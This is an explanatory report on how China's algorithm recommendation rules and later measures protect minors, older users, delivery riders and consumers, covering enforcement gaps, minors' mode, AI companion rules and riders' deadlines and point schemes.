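# Protections for minors, older people, delivery workers and consumers in China's algorithm recommendation rules

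## What do the four articles require, and who enforces them?

The Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the Provisions) are a Chinese regulation on the software that internet platforms use to choose what each user sees. Four government agencies issued them on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. Much of the text covers news feeds, trending lists and the spread of information. Four of the 35 articles protect groups that a platform's algorithms might harm: minors (Article 18), older people (Article 19), workers who get jobs through an app (Article 20) and consumers (Article 21). Each sets a welfare target, meaning an interest such as rest, safety or a fair price that an algorithm's designers must serve or at least not harm.

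The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, began the work alone. On 27 August 2021 it published a draft, translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021). The draft allowed a month for comments and designated the CAC and its local offices as enforcers. Three more bodies had joined by the final version: the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces competition, pricing and consumer law; the Ministry of Public Security; and the industry ministry, which oversees telecommunications. The CAC kept "overall coordination".

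Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated the final text and listed the main changes from the draft. The final text added an article on older people and a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic ends, and dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags". Webster sees SAMR's influence in the monopoly ban. The article on workers, which in the draft required platforms to protect their rights in general, now specifies pay, rest and holidays.

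Article 2 defines "recommendation" broadly, covering five kinds of algorithm that provide information to users: those that generate content, personalise it, rank it, filter search results, or make dispatch decisions. A food delivery app gives a rider information when it offers an order and a deadline, so its dispatch algorithm falls under the same rules as a video feed. China Justice Observer's *China Strengthens Regulation of Algorithm Recommendation Services from TikTok and Other Providers* (2022) used both TikTok and the delivery platform Meituan as examples.

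### Four kinds of duty

Article 18 requires platforms to make wholesome material easy for minors to find, for instance by building a version of the app for them. It forbids pushing content that could lead them to copy dangerous acts or pick up bad habits, and forbids using recommendation to lead them into internet addiction. Article 19 requires platforms to suit their services to older people's needs in travel, medical care, shopping and everyday business, and to monitor for online fraud. Article 20 requires platforms that dispatch work to protect workers' lawful rights to pay and rest, and to "establish and perfect" their algorithms for allocating orders and setting pay, working time, rewards and penalties. Article 21 forbids platforms from using algorithms to set unreasonably different prices or other terms based on a consumer's preferences or buying habits. Chinese consumers call this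 practice 大数据杀熟, "big data killing the familiar", because loyal customers pay more.

For a designer these are quite different requests. The addiction clause forbids an outcome. The pricing clause forbids a use of data. The article on workers guarantees an interest, and the article on older people asks for an adapted service. (The articles are not pure types. Article 18 also asks for an adapted service, and Article 21 bites only where the difference in treatment is "unreasonable".)

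Forbidding an outcome requires much less of a company than telling it to maximise something. Suppose a video app ranks clips by the viewing time it expects from each. Article 18 lets the app keep maximising viewing time, provided the feed does not lead a child into addiction. If the article instead required the company to maximise the child's wellbeing, the company would have to measure wellbeing and give up viewing time whenever that would raise wellbeing even slightly. Under the ban, the company only has to avoid leading the child into addiction, and it has a strong commercial reason to do no more. The protection therefore depends heavily on what counts as addiction, which the Provisions do not define.

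The pricing ban restricts which data a company may use to set prices. Two customers may lawfully pay different prices for the same room if, for example, they booked on different days. The company breaks the rule when the difference comes from what it knows about their tastes and habits, so an inspector would need to see which data went into the price. Article 20 protects workers' "lawful" pay and rest but sets no minimum for either, so the minimums have to come from labour law.

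Article 6, in the earlier chapter on information, takes a different form from the others. It requires platforms to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy", the official phrase for uplifting content that agrees with the Party's line. Article 11 names front pages, trending searches and pop-up windows as places for such content. The duty to spread positive energy comes closer than anything else in the Provisions to an instruction to maximise, because no amount is defined as enough.

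Several general duties support the four protections:

- Article 8 requires regular reviews of algorithms and forbids models that lead any user, of whatever age, into addiction or excessive spending.
- Article 16 requires platforms to tell users that an algorithm is at work and to publish its basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms.
- Article 17 gives users a way to turn off personalisation or the recommendations altogether, and to delete the tags a platform has put on them. Where an algorithm has a major influence on users' interests, the platform must explain it.
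- Article 22 requires a working complaints channel with stated deadlines.

The option to turn off algorithmic recommendations probably helps delivery riders less than it helps viewers, because riders get their orders through the dispatch algorithm. The duties to publish, explain and answer complaints matter more for riders.

### Which duties carry a fine

The official Chinese text, 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), splits the duties into two groups for punishment. Article 31 covers ten provisions, including Articles 8, 16, 17 and 22. If another law already punishes the breach, that law applies. Otherwise, the agencies issue a warning or public criticism and order the platform to fix the problem by a deadline. They suspend its information updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan only if it refuses or the case is serious.

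Article 32 covers violations of most of the remaining articles, including all four protections. The agencies handle these under "relevant laws, administrative regulations, and departmental rules". A platform that cheats an older user, overworks a rider or overcharges a regular customer breaks the Provisions, but it can be fined only under another law, regulation or rule.

The drafters moved duties between the two groups. The table compares the August 2021 draft with the final text. "Own fine" means the Provisions supply a fine where no other law does.

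| Duty (article in the final text) | August 2021 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| No models that lead users into addiction or overspending (8) | Own fine | Own fine |
| Publish how the algorithm works (16) | Own fine | Own fine |
| Let users switch off personalisation (17) | Other laws | Own fine |
| Explain algorithms with a major effect on users (17) | Other laws | Own fine |
| Run a complaints channel (22) | Own fine | Own fine |
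| Show mainstream-value content in prominent places (11) | Own fine | Other laws |
| Uphold mainstream value orientations (6) | Other laws | Other laws |
| Protect minors, workers and consumers (18, 20, 21) | Other laws | Other laws |
| Serve older people (19) | No such article | Other laws |

The fine also rose from the draft's range of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan. The final rules still left enforcement of the protections for minors, workers and consumers to other laws, and did the same for the new article on older people.

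This matters more for some groups than for others. A feed that gets a twelve-year-old addicted breaches Article 8 as well as Article 18, so the regulator can impose a fine through Article 8. Consumers can also rely on pricing and consumer law. Workers are worse off because existing labour law often doesn't fit them. *困在算法里的8400万劳动者，将迎来权益保障新规* (2026), a report in the magazine Caijing (财经杂志), cites the official drafting note to a new set of labour rules, which acknowledges that existing labour law is hard to apply directly to platform work. For years, Article 32 therefore referred to laws that were often unsuited to delivery riders.

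Drafts from 2026 would change part of this. The largest is a redraft of the Internet Information Service Management Measures, an administrative regulation from 2000 that ranks above the Provisions. The CAC published it on 3 July 2026 and took comments until 2 August. According to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026), the redraft would expand the Measures from 27 articles to 94 and absorb duties from dozens of narrower rules, including those on recommendation algorithms. *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), from the state broadcaster's 央视新闻, mentions duties to keep minors from becoming addicted to online services and to serve older and disabled people. A summary by the Shanghai business outlet Yicai (第一财经), *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), reports that the redraft would also strengthen protection for workers directly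 connected with platform services and align its penalties with the Cybersecurity Law and the law on protecting minors.

That would move three of the four protections to a higher rank of law. The Yicai summary lists no counterpart to the ban on pricing based on consumers' habits, and it gives no fine amounts. The protection of minors seems most likely to get its own penalty, since the summary names the statute on minors, but this depends on the redraft's final liability chapter.

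The draft amendment to the E-Commerce Law, which SAMR and the Ministry of Commerce released on 4 July 2026, would bring larger fines. The lawyers 射手矢, 森脇 and colleagues (2026) report in *China Legal Update* that the worst violations could draw a new fine of up to 5% of the previous year's turnover. The draft would also oblige platforms to safeguard the lawful rights of workers as well as merchants (NPC Observer, *中华人民共和国电子商务法（修正草案征求意见稿）*, 2026). On 8 October the labour ministry published its draft rules for platform workers, which have 54 articles, including provisions on algorithms and legal liability, and are open for comment until 8 November (郭, *让数千万人走出算法之困，新就业形态迎首部专属规章*, 2026). The CAC would lead the supervision of algorithms under these rules, as 财经杂志 notes, so the internet regulator would remain the main enforcer even for a labour rule.

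### Campaigns, a negative list and pledges

The CAC can impose little under the Provisions themselves, so it has worked mostly through campaigns. In September 2021 it and eight other departments gave themselves about three years to build a complete system of algorithm governance, according to a Chinese legal commentary that CSIS, a Washington think tank, published in translation. Just after that period ended, the CAC and three other departments ran a large campaign against what they called typical problems of platform algorithms, from November 2024 to February 2025.

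The Yicai (第一财经) editorial *加强平台数据、算法等方面监管需要更多“工具”* (2026) judges that the campaign clearly worked. It reports that leading platforms gave extra weight to positive-energy content, secured users' power to choose, made recommendations more varied and became more open about their algorithms. The editorial is weak evidence of the campaign's effect because it gives no figures and does not list changes in riders' pay or customers' prices among the results.

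The next instrument, issued in January 2026 by the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body, was much narrower. It is a trial "negative list" of forbidden algorithm practices for "lifestyle service" platforms (food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, online shopping, online travel and ticketing). 第一财经 says the list mainly targets opaque algorithms, algorithmic discrimination, and collusion between companies through their algorithms, and describes it as a move from correcting problems afterwards to setting limits in advance.

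Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026), from the state news agency, adds biased allocation of orders, unfair pricing and excessive penalties for late delivery. Under the list, several platforms promised not to vary the allocation of orders by a rider's or driver's gender, age or past record of accepting orders. Platforms also promised not to vary the price of the same purchase by browsing history, spending record or willingness to pay. These promises are more specific than Article 21, which depends on the word "unreasonable". An inspector can check whether a dispatch algorithm uses age as an input, but a company's lawyers could argue at length over whether a difference in treatment is unreasonable.

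The CAC then called the companies to a meeting. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China deployed trial implementation of negative list of algorithms* (2026) dates it to 3 February, and MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026) reports that 19 major platforms attended. Local regulators told platforms to inspect themselves and correct any problems they found. On 8 May the CAC reported the first results. According to TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, these were 63 measures carried out by 14 platforms, along with 139 commitments. Meituan announced 13 measures.

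These totals count the companies' own announcements, and a commitment to consult riders counts as much as a commitment to abolish a fine. The report's complaint about platforms is more informative. The CAC found that some were practising "selective rectification" and that some would not change anything until their competitors did.

Competition helps explain the second habit. A delivery company that gives its riders more time than its rival does risks losing customers to the faster service. Each company may be willing to change only if the others do too, which is a good argument for a rule that binds the whole industry at once and a reason to doubt one that relies on voluntary pledges. 第一财经 says more bluntly that platforms comply on the surface, return to their old practices after each penalty, and undermine the rules through "symbolic" implementation. The CAC has promised special inspections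 where necessary and penalties for serious violations.

So far, regulators have imposed heavy fines on platforms under other rules. In July 2026, SAMR fined the travel platform Trip.com 5.179 billion yuan for abusing a dominant market position, more than 50,000 times the top fine in Article 31. In September, Beijing's market regulator opened cases against four travel platforms, including Meituan, over high commissions and opaque algorithms. Regulators also want the data they would need to check platforms' promises. In July 2026, nine departments led by the Ministry of Commerce issued a document pushing platforms to give them access to necessary algorithm data.

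### Welfare policy or control over platforms

The four articles can be read as real social policy, because rest for delivery riders and fair prices for hotel rooms have little to do with controlling speech and cost the platforms money. The commentary that CSIS translated argues that protection for platform workers depended on scandals and viral essays before the Provisions, and that a standing duty would make it an ordinary part of compliance. It also sees value in regulating an algorithm's design before harm occurs. Wang Limei, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, similarly argues in 央视新闻 that the 2026 redraft's required modes for minors and services for older people build social responsibility into the product and move platforms from maximising traffic towards maximising users' wellbeing. This is a fair description of the law's aims but overstates how far its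 mechanism goes, because the articles forbid certain harms and otherwise let platforms go on maximising traffic.

The text also supports the other reading. Between the draft and the final version, the promotion of "socialist core values" moved from the end of Article 1's list of purposes to near the front. The CAC's official explanation, quoted in the translated commentary, puts "ideological security" ahead of fairness and users' rights. Article 24 requires a platform to register its algorithm if the service can sway public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of its effect on wages. The redraft in the CAC's notice (国家互联网信息办公室 (2026)) requires both platforms and their regulators to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party.

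Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, openly describes steering as the redraft's purpose. He told CCTV News that it uses mainstream values to govern algorithms and corrects platforms' habit of putting traffic ahead of guidance. He means this as praise, but a critic could make the same statement as an accusation and add that the 2024–25 campaign got "positive energy" content a weight in the ranking formula, something no protected group has received.

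The penalties are some evidence against the view that the drafters cared only about ideology, though they do not settle the question. If that were their only concern, it would be odd to remove the fine for breaking the rule on displaying mainstream content and add one for denying users the right to switch off personalisation. Platforms still could not ignore content, because other laws punish forbidden material. The negative list is even harder to explain as thought control, since it applies to takeaways, taxis and train tickets.

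The list does fit another sense of control. A Party commission wrote it, the CAC summoned the companies, the companies made promises, and the CAC announced which kinds of promises had fallen short. The people it was meant to protect had a small part in this. Article 22 lets a rider or a customer complain to the platform, and Article 30 lets anyone report a breach to the authorities, who must deal with it. But the Provisions create no right to compensation of their own, and the agencies decide whether a report ends in a warning, a fine or another round of pledges.

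## What must platforms do for minors and older users?

Article 18 requires platforms to adapt their services to minors and prohibits them from pushing harmful content to minors or leading them into addiction, but it does not define the key terms. Later rules have added much of the detail, mostly by replacing words such as "addiction" with settings that an inspector can check.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the Regulations on the Protection of Minors in Cyberspace, which have been in force since 1 January 2024 and outrank the Provisions. Officials called them the country's first comprehensive legislation on protecting minors online, in a briefing republished by Zhengzhou's city government (郑州市政府). Companies must build a minors' mode, a setting that limits what a child sees in an app and how long they can use it. They must also promptly change any content, function or rule that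 may get minors addicted, and publish a yearly report on their work against addiction.

The duty to change features is broader than Article 18, which forbids using recommendation to lead a child into addiction. A video app that plays the next clip automatically could defend itself under Article 18 by saying that autoplay is for convenience. Under the Regulations, the company has to change the feature if it may cause addiction, whatever its purpose. Someone still has to show that autoplay has that effect, and the companies hold most of the data.

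### What happens in a video app

Minors' mode grew out of limits that each app ran separately. Feng reported in *Chinese version of TikTok limits kids under 14 to 40 minutes* that Douyin was restricting users under 14 to 40 minutes a day, between 6 am and 10 pm. A child who had used up the 40 minutes could open another video app.

The CAC's guidelines of November 2024 put the main controls on the phone. According to a CAC official's answers, published with a report by 新华社 (2024), the Chinese service of the state news agency, a parent should be able to turn on minors' mode with one tap and set the child's age range. The phone, its app store and the apps should then switch to the mode together.

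A video app in minors' mode draws on a separate pool of vetted content and first recommends items suited to the child's age. Children under three get audio, to keep them off the screen, and those from three to seven get material for early learning and developing interests. A child can still search the whole pool. The phone adds up the time spent across all apps, prompts the child to rest, and by default stops service when the time limit is reached and during the night. Emergency and educational functions do not count towards the total.

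For the time limits, the CAC's 2023 draft proposed these defaults, according to the Indian news outlet DT Next:

| Age | Default daily total in the 2023 draft |
|---|---|
| Under 8 | 40 minutes |
| 8 to 15 | 1 hour |
| 16 and 17 | 2 hours |

The draft also proposed a rest reminder after 30 minutes of continuous use and no service from 10 pm to 6 am. The final guidelines recommend a daily total for each age group, again as a default that parents can change. The CAC official stressed that none of these limits is compulsory for users.

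The mode limits which videos the algorithm can recommend and how long a child can watch, but a company can still rank the permitted videos by expected viewing time. A nine-year-old might therefore get an hour of very compelling science videos, which is probably better than three hours of unrestricted videos.

Adoption of the minors' mode took a few months. MLex's *China officially unveil mobile Internet mode for minors* (2025) reports that the phone makers Honor, OPPO, Vivo and Xiaomi, and platforms including Douyin, WeChat, Tencent Video and Weibo, published user manuals for the mode on 29 April 2025. Earlier that month, a national standards committee had issued technical requirements that regulators and outside assessors can use to check the mode. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardization Technical Committee released cybersecurity standard practice guidelines* lists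 requirements including parental controls on installing apps and making purchases, limits on social interaction, and app stores that sort apps by age. The committee released a draft national standard for comment that July.

Children can easily avoid the minor protection mode. In *Development Positioning, Existing Problems, and Innovation Pathways of the Minor Protection Mode* (2026), Fang Zengquan, Wu Jingjing and Yang Shuyi of Beijing Normal University report that children usually do this by browsing as guests, opening a second account or borrowing someone else's device. Most platforms rely on the age a user types in or on a phone number. Small games that run inside a larger app are another gap. Turning the mode on for the whole phone helps against second accounts, but a child can still borrow a phone where it is off.

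### Lawful content that may harm minors

Article 18's ban on pushing harmful content became more specific on 1 March 2026, when classification rules from the CAC and seven other departments took effect. The rules cover lawful material because other laws already prohibit illegal content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Classification measures for online information*. Their definition of harmful content, as quoted by the Chinese news portal 网易, closely follows Article 18 in covering content that may lead minors to imitate unsafe acts, breach social morality or pick up bad habits. It adds content that may provoke extreme emotions. The rules sort this material into four types, with examples of each. MLex's *China unveils measures to classify harmful online content for minors* (2026) reports that they also cover the misuse of children's images. According to Fang and colleagues, the rules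 also require precautions against the risks from recommendation algorithms and generative AI.

The classification matters most when combined with the 2024 Regulations, which forbid platforms from showing this kind of content on front pages, in pop-ups or in trending searches. The officials' summary of that ban does not limit it to children's accounts. If the ban covers all accounts, a clip that might encourage a twelve-year-old to try a dangerous stunt could not appear on adults' front pages either, although adults could still look for it.

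Douyin says it removed more than 430,000 videos and penalised over 16,000 accounts during a campaign to protect minors in the summer of 2025 (cited by Fang and colleagues). These figures don't measure how much harmful material children still saw.

### Do the limits work?

Most children do not use minors' mode regularly. In the 2025 survey that Fang and colleagues analyse, 48.3% of minors had never used it or did not know of it, and 23.9% used it often or always. Only 27% of parents often switched it on. The article gives no sample size, so the exact percentages may be imprecise, but the gap between non-use and frequent use among minors is large.

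The article also credits the mode with benefits its data cannot show. It cites the finding that 86% of minors spend under three hours a day online as a sign that time management works. But fewer than a quarter regularly use the mode, so most of that 86% must be staying under three hours for other reasons. The finding that 41.7% considered apps' recommendations varied and helpful is not evidence for the mode either, because the question was about recommendations in general.

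Fang and colleagues attribute the low use partly to dull content. Children go online mainly for fun and to talk to friends, but platforms fill the mode with popular science and lessons and disable much of the commenting, posting and chatting. Platforms also earn little from the mode, so they have little reason to improve it. Some update the content only for the school holidays.

Liu Xiaochun, a legal scholar at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *从限制到调控* (2025) that the system for protecting minors has to identify the child, set permissions and equip the parents, but lacks the information to do these well. Liu proposes using AI to tailor the protection to each child.

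Games are a harder test of time limits because the limits are compulsory. In November 2019 China restricted players under 18 to an hour and a half a day, or three hours on public holidays. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, compared the eleven weeks before and after the change. Their data came from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games, and covered about 7 billion hours of play on 2.4 billion player profiles in China. They counted play as heavy if it exceeded four hours a day on six days of a week.

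The share of profiles with heavy play rose from 0.77% to 0.88%, which made the odds of heavy play 1.14 times as high. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything below a doubling as too small to matter. Countries with no such rule, including Belgium and Sweden, had larger rises over the same weeks. In a second test, the researchers followed 10,000 individual players and again found no reduction. Play also did not fall after September 2021, when China limited minors to one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

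This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the data don't include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playtime in its Chinese games in September 2020. If the share in Unity's games was similar, every minor in China could have stopped playing and total playtime would have dropped by only about 6%. Average weekly play per profile rose by about 7%, from 1.64 hours to 1.76, so normal fluctuation could have hidden a drop of that size. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a fall among minors, though they still think the most likely explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Their sample also leans towards small studios, which may check ages less carefully than Tencent does.

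Tencent's own figures, according to Fang and colleagues, show that minors' share of playtime in its domestic games had fallen to a record low of 0.2% by 2024. But a boy playing on his father's account counts as an adult, and in the 2025 survey 22% of minors said there were many ways round the limits on games. The share has probably fallen, though by much less than Tencent's figures suggest.

None of this evidence is about recommendation feeds. Zendle and colleagues studied compulsory limits on games, while minors' mode is a voluntary setting that covers video, chat and shopping as well. The comparison still gives some reason for pessimism, since a setting that parents must choose to switch on is unlikely to restrict use more than a legal limit with identity checks. A proper test would compare the total viewing time of similar children with and without the mode, including time on other people's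 phones.

### Privacy, evasion and control

Stopping children from posing as adults reduces users' privacy, because platforms have to check adults too and the better methods need more data. Fang and colleagues propose estimating age from registration details, linked devices, viewing history and past interactions. This would close some gaps, but it would do so by building a detailed profile of each child, which seems at odds with protecting children.

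Defenders of minors' mode can reply that it needs very little data, because a parent only has to pick an age range. Regulators have also begun to check what companies do with the data they hold. The law firm Han Kun explains in *国家网信办启动未成年人个人信息保护合规审计报送* (2026) that every company handling minors' personal information must now report a compliance audit each year, with the first reports due by the end of January 2026. Small firms are not exempt. The audits may curb misuse, but they leave a choice between trusting parents, which protects privacy but is easy to evade, and checking everybody, which is harder to evade but gives up that privacy.

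Evasion matters less if the aim is to help willing families. A parent who wants a six-year-old to stop watching at bedtime gets a useful tool, and the child is unlikely to open a second account. The case is much weaker for a fifteen-year-old. Limits designed for young children block the talking and posting that teenagers most want, which gives teenagers a motive to evade them, and they also have the skill to do so.

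Some critics object to the mode's content rules rather than its time limits. Li (2023), in *Why does China want kids to spend less time on their phones?*, reported that when the CAC proposed the mode in 2023, some saw it as a way to limit young people's access to information. The final guidelines partly support this view, since they ask companies to fill the mode with content that has "correct" values, and officials influence what counts as correct. The best reply is that the mode is optional and parents can adjust it. This addresses the concern about the mode fairly well, but not the concern about the front-page ban, which parents can't switch off.

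### Article 19 and older people

Article 19 is mostly about older people's access to services. It requires platforms to provide suitable "smart services" under the relevant state rules. Its list of everyday needs, from travel to official errands, follows a plan that the State Council's General Office issued in November 2020, after many older people had struggled with services that had moved onto smartphones. The plan called for providers to make apps easier to use and to keep older methods, such as paying in cash, available.

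The industry ministry turned part of the plan into a design standard for apps in 2021. Versions for older people must have main text of at least 18 points and cannot include advertising or buttons that lure users into downloads or payments. A ride-hailing app can meet these requirements with a simpler screen, without changing how it matches passengers to drivers.

Article 19 affects the ranking of content only through its duty to monitor, identify and handle information connected with telephone and online fraud. A platform that detects a fake investment scheme can hardly go on recommending it to older users. This duty also has more force than the rest of the article because, in DigiChina's translation of the final text, Article 7 separately requires every platform to have systems against such fraud, and a breach of Article 7 can bring a fine under the Provisions themselves.

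Article 19 has no counterpart to Article 18's bans on harmful content and on leading users into addiction, so the rules restrict an older user's feed much less than a child's. A retired man might watch short videos for seven hours a day, many of them promoting useless but legal health tonics. Large text makes those videos easier to watch. The fraud duty does not apply unless the sellers are cheating him, so his main protection is Article 8's general ban on addictive models. Nobody has a parent's authority to set a time limit for him, and most adults would resent anyone suggesting one.

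### AI companions

Chatbots that act as friends or partners make these concerns more acute, because a lonely user may become attached to the service itself. China now has separate rules for them. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services*, the CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025 and adopted the final version on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. The CAC issued them jointly with the state planning commission, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and SAMR.

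The final scope is somewhat narrower than that of the December 2025 draft, which covered products that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with people. The final text, in the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires the emotional interaction to be continuous. It clearly covers a virtual girlfriend but probably not a cheerful shopping assistant.

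China's rules on human-like AI interaction services extend Article 18's content ban for minors from recommended to generated material. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotions or promote harmful habits. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that providers must carry out safety assessments and take measures against addiction, and that both minors and older users receive heightened protection.

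The CAC's draft would require providers to get a guardian's explicit consent before offering a minor emotional companionship. Guardians could block particular characters, limit the time minors spend on the service and stop payments. Providers would help older users name an emergency contact, and would alert that person if the user's life, health or property seemed to be in danger. The draft also barred services from impersonating an older user's relatives. This would prevent a common type of fraud, but a widow would also be unable to talk to a simulation of her husband, which some people might find comforting.

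Age is a rough guide to who needs this protection. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026) that the final rules classify vulnerable users by too simple a standard, and that providers should also consider users' mental state. A depressed 35-year-old, for example, may be in more danger from an AI companion than a contented 70-year-old. But providers would then have to judge users' mental health from their private conversations.

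## How do the rules reach delivery workers' deadlines and pay?

On 8 September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* ("People"), which belongs to a state-owned publishing house, published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System". The article was about the software behind China's two big food delivery platforms, Meituan and Ele.me. The reporters spent six months on it and interviewed about 30 riders, as well as station managers, traffic police and sociologists. The platforms declined to discuss their algorithms. Chuang (2020), a left-wing collective that writes about labour in China, translated the article into English.

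A former Meituan station manager told the magazine that the longest time allowed for a 3 km delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. This is one man's account of one platform, though the magazine also cites an industry average that fell by ten minutes between 2016 and 2019. Lateness cost riders money. A part-time rider who arrived one minute late lost half the delivery fee. A rider in Hunan worked through a storm until 2 a.m., then found that his monthly pay had fallen because so many of his orders were late.

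Riders could not legally follow some of the routes. One rider had a screenshot of the app sending him almost 2 km against traffic. A video blogger who tried the job found that the app gave her walking directions, which ignore one-way streets, and based her delivery time on them. Riders who obeyed the law on such routes were likely to be late.

The magazine relies on police counts to show that the job is dangerous. In Shanghai, a rider was killed or hurt about every two days in the first half of 2017, and Chengdu had 196 accidents with 155 casualties in 2018. The counts aren't adjusted for the number of riders or the distance they rode, so nobody can tell from them whether the work became more dangerous as deadlines shrank or whether there were more riders.

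### How a deadline shrinks

Caixin Global's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) describes a vicious cycle in which riders speed to meet a deadline, the system records their faster times, and those times lead to shorter deadlines.

The deadline depends heavily on whose times the company uses. Suppose, for example, that nine riders lawfully cover the same 3 km in 26, 28, 30, 33, 35, 37, 40, 44 and 50 minutes. The company can set the deadline at the average of the three fastest times or at the middle time. Suppose that every rider who would be late then saves five minutes by jumping red lights, and the company recalculates the deadline from the new times.

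| | Three fastest riders | Middle rider |
|---|---|---|
| First deadline | 28 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Riders who would be late | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Next deadline | about 26 minutes | 33 minutes |

Chinese officials call the second method 算法取中, "the algorithm takes the middle". It gives riders more time than the first, but the deadline still falls because the data include trips on which riders saved time by breaking the law. Excluding those trips would lower the deadline further. In the example, this would remove the four slowest riders and leave five with a middle time of 30 minutes. To correct for the shortcuts, the company would have to keep those four riders in the data and add back the minutes they saved illegally.

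Nobody outside the companies has shown how much of the fall came from this loop. The station manager also remembered three notices from Meituan telling stations to speed up, which suggests that managers cut some of the time themselves. A rule about training data would not stop managers from making such cuts again.

### From the first replies to Article 20

Both platforms replied the day after the report came out. Meituan promised riders eight extra minutes, and more in bad weather. Ele.me added a button that let customers give a rider five or ten more minutes, and said it would stop punishing riders with good records for late deliveries. Many people complained that the button shifted responsibility to customers. A commenter quoted in Sixth Tone's *After Viral Exposé, China's Takeout Platforms Vow to 'Do Better'* objected, more seriously, that riders would use the extra minutes to take more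 orders. This seems likely because platforms pay riders by the order, so the extra minutes may make each trip safer without giving riders more rest.

In July 2021 the labour ministry and seven other departments issued guidance on platform workers' rights. 新华社 (2021) reported that the guidance recognised a third kind of worker, whom a company manages without meeting the full legal test for employment. Companies were to sign written agreements with these workers, and the guidance also covered pay, rest and injuries. That month, SAMR and six other bodies issued separate guidance on food delivery, in which they told platforms not to judge riders by "the strictest algorithm" and to use 算法取中 (roughly, "taking the middle value by algorithm") instead.

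The guidance was more specific than Article 20 of the Provisions, the binding rule that followed it. Article 20 does not mention delivery deadlines or 算法取中 ("taking the algorithmic middle"), and it has no fine of its own.

The link between the magazine report and Article 20 is plausible but loose. The closest official parallel Chuang cites is a November 2020 post in which the CAC urged companies not to make people "prisoners to algorithms", but that post was about consumers, not riders. The drafters added pay and rest to the final text of Article 20, but both were already in the July guidance. The report probably helped make riders a political issue, and the labour ministry probably supplied the article's substance, but this is an inference from dates and wording.

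### Points instead of fines

Fines for lateness continued for several years after Article 20 took effect. Meituan began to drop them for full-time riders in 2022 and started a trial with part-time riders in Quanzhou in December 2024, according to 赵 (2026), in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商*. Its present scheme, the 安准卡 (roughly, "safe and on-time card"), now covers the whole country and works like points on a driving licence. Riders lose points for late deliveries, and those whose scores fall too low have to take training or stop receiving orders for a time.

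Taobao Flash Sale, Alibaba's successor to Ele.me, has a similar scheme for part-time riders. Lu Hanzhi and Chen Yangyuan (2026), in *抽成降了、超时免罚了、判责有人管了*, report that the scheme has a base of 70 points, pays a bonus above 75 and takes off at most two points for a late order. A rider on 76 points who loses two for a late order loses the bonus, even though the company has not fined him.

Late fines have ended at these two companies only in the sense that a late order no longer brings an automatic deduction from pay. Lateness can still reduce riders' bonuses, and frequent lateness can stop them from receiving orders. Yicai editor Qin Xin'an, seeking to reassure customers who fear slower deliveries, points out in *为平台取消超时罚款叫好* (2026) that the new schemes still tie bonuses and order priority to punctuality.

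Points are still gentler than the old fines, because one bad trip usually matters less. Luo Jiankang, a rider quoted in 中国宁波网's *算法治理落地！* (2026), no longer panics at red lights. Another rider, Huang Lixiang, told reporters the change made little difference to him because he is usually on time, and that five or ten more minutes per delivery would be more humane.

Platforms still fine riders for other reasons. In October 2026 财经杂志 described a rider in Henan province who reached a restaurant and found it did not take delivery orders. He cancelled the order, and the platform fined him 50 yuan. It rejected his appeal because his evidence did not show the restaurant's details.

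The most quoted figures on the change are hard to use. 中国宁波网 reports that after fines ended in some trial cities, the late rate rose by about 0.8% and complaints fell by 12%. The article attributes these figures only to "data", which can't be traced further, and names no company, city or period. In its own statement, Meituan says only that customers' experience and riders' interests stayed broadly stable during its trial.

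The first figure is also ambiguous. If 3% of orders were late before, a rise of 0.8 percentage points would mean about a quarter more late orders, while a relative rise of 0.8% would be too small to notice. Neither figure measures accidents, which were the main reason to drop the fines.

Research on ride-hailing gives some reason to worry about scores. In *新就业形态健康发展视域下平台劳动控制的政治经济学分析* (2026), a study of drivers in four cities, Liu Yong, Zhang Ruiqi and Zhou Shaodong found that drivers commonly "nurture" their accounts, working to maintain the standing that their orders depend on, and that their pay persistently lags behind the effort. Food delivery may differ, but its points systems give workers a similar motive to protect their standing.

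### Hours, red lights and who gets the orders

Meituan now sends riders a rest reminder after eight hours and logs them off after twelve, according to 凤凰网科技's *美团推进算法治理优化* (2026), which relays the company's account. These hours include only time with an order in hand, so a rider who also spends two hours waiting for work is logged off after fourteen hours out. The rider can then keep working on a rival's app.

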